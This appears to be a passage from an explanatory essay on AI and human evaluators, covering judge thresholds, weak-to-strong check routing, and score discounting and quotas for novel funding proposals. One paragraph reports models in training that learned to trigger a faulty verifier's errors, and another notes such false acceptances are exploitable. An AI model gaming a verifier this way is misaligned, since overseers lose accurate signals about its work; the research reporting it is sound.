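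Developers also need to reset the threshold when they change the producer, since an evaluator may give higher scores to everything a stronger producer writes. The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the producer gets. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software issues in a single attempt. Adding a judge with a fixed threshold reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected working patches when there was no other attempt to use. The best results came from using no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

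Adjusting the threshold requires new labels for each new producer, and a set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust. A new threshold also can't restore lost sensitivity. If the worse evaluator's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves with equal spread, its sensitivity (d′) is about 0.8. Cutting its false acceptance rate from 30% to 1% would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 18% to 40%, but the evaluator would reject 94% of right answers and accept only about one candidate in 66.

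### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

Evaluators can save effort by using a weak check first and a strong one only when the weak check is inconclusive. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a weak check that scores each answer from 0 to 1. Their system rejects answers that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a strong check. They prove that this kind of rule is optimal if the scores are accurate probabilities, meaning, for example, that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are right.

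The system also sends a small random sample of the clear cases to the strong check. Without this sample, it could not measure how often the weak check is wrong despite high confidence, or adjust the thresholds accordingly.

| | Strong check on every answer | Strong check on selected answers | Reduction in strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 44.2% solved, 5.32 checks per puzzle | 43.1% solved, 2.87 checks | 46% |
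| Hardest competition maths problems | 63.5% solved, 2.8 checks per problem | 60% solved, 2 checks | 29% |

The weak check alone solved 33.6% of the Sudoku puzzles, so selective checking recovered most of the difference with about half the resources. On the hardest maths problems, which most need checking, it saved less and lost more accuracy because the weak check's scores were less decisive.

The method also controls error rates only on average. Suppose two-thirds of the wrong answers are to easy questions and a third are to hard ones. A false acceptance rate of 5% on the easy questions and 35% on the hard ones would still meet an overall target of 15%. Separate thresholds for hard and easy questions could prevent this but would require more strong checks. Kiyani and colleagues also treat the strong check as always right, which is reasonable for Sudoku but not for a referee judging a new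 line of research.

Occasional strong checks during training can stop some exploits. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on every tenth step, models that would have levelled off kept improving. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept triggering the faulty verifier's errors and learned to do so while also giving right answers.

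Forms of routing that use less compute can correct false rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that consults a small language model only when a fixed rule rejects an answer. The method improved the trained model by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But they did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted, and those are the errors a model in training can exploit.

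### Discounting scores for unfamiliar work

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the optimizer's curse by shrinking each estimate towards what the evaluator expected beforehand, and shrinking noisier estimates more. In the example, the funder would multiply familiar scores by 0.8 and novel scores by 0.2 before ranking them, and then choose the best option on the available evidence.

Discounting raises the average quality of what the funder supports, but novel proposals almost never win. To beat a familiar proposal with an adjusted score of 2.2, a novel one would need a raw score of 11, nearly five standard deviations above average. Because the two groups are equally good, the truly best proposal is novel in one case out of ten, yet the funder rejects nearly all of the best novel work.

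The funder must also know how noisy the scores are. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on charitable funding, argues that the curse is most worrying where people understand the uncertainty poorly, and that Bayesian adjustments may not solve the problem. This is a serious objection for novel work. If the true error on novel proposals were 0.5 instead of 2, the discount would be four times too severe. But making no adjustment also assumes that the noise is equal for all proposals or small enough to ignore.

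*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models two groups of candidates with equal average quality, one of which is harder to judge. If fewer than half of all candidates can be selected, a selector who takes the highest scores picks too many from the harder-to-judge group. In this model, selecting the same share of each group instead always raises the average quality of those selected, and it does not require knowing the size of the errors.

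For example, suppose a funder supports the top tenth of a large pool like the one above. If it chooses by raw score, about a quarter of the chosen proposals are novel and average quality is 1.38. A quota that takes the top tenth of each group raises average quality to 1.49. Full discounting raises it to 1.53 but excludes nearly all the novel proposals. The quota gets most of that improvement and still supports some novel work. But someone has to decide which proposals count as novel, and if novel proposals really are worse on average, the quota can lower quality.

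Better information about the novel proposals would help more than any adjustment to their scores. Averaging 16 independent evaluations of each proposal would reduce the error from 2 to 0.5, but ten proposals would need 160 evaluations. Averaging also reduces only the errors that evaluators don't share.

Funders can also test a few ideas before committing most of their money. If the best novel proposal scores 3.4 and the best familiar one 2.8, the novel proposal still has about a 6% chance of being the better of the two, and a test could show whether it is. Whether the test is worth funding depends on its price. Si and colleagues' experiment took about a hundred hours per idea, so testing all ten novel proposals at that rate would take about a thousand hours.
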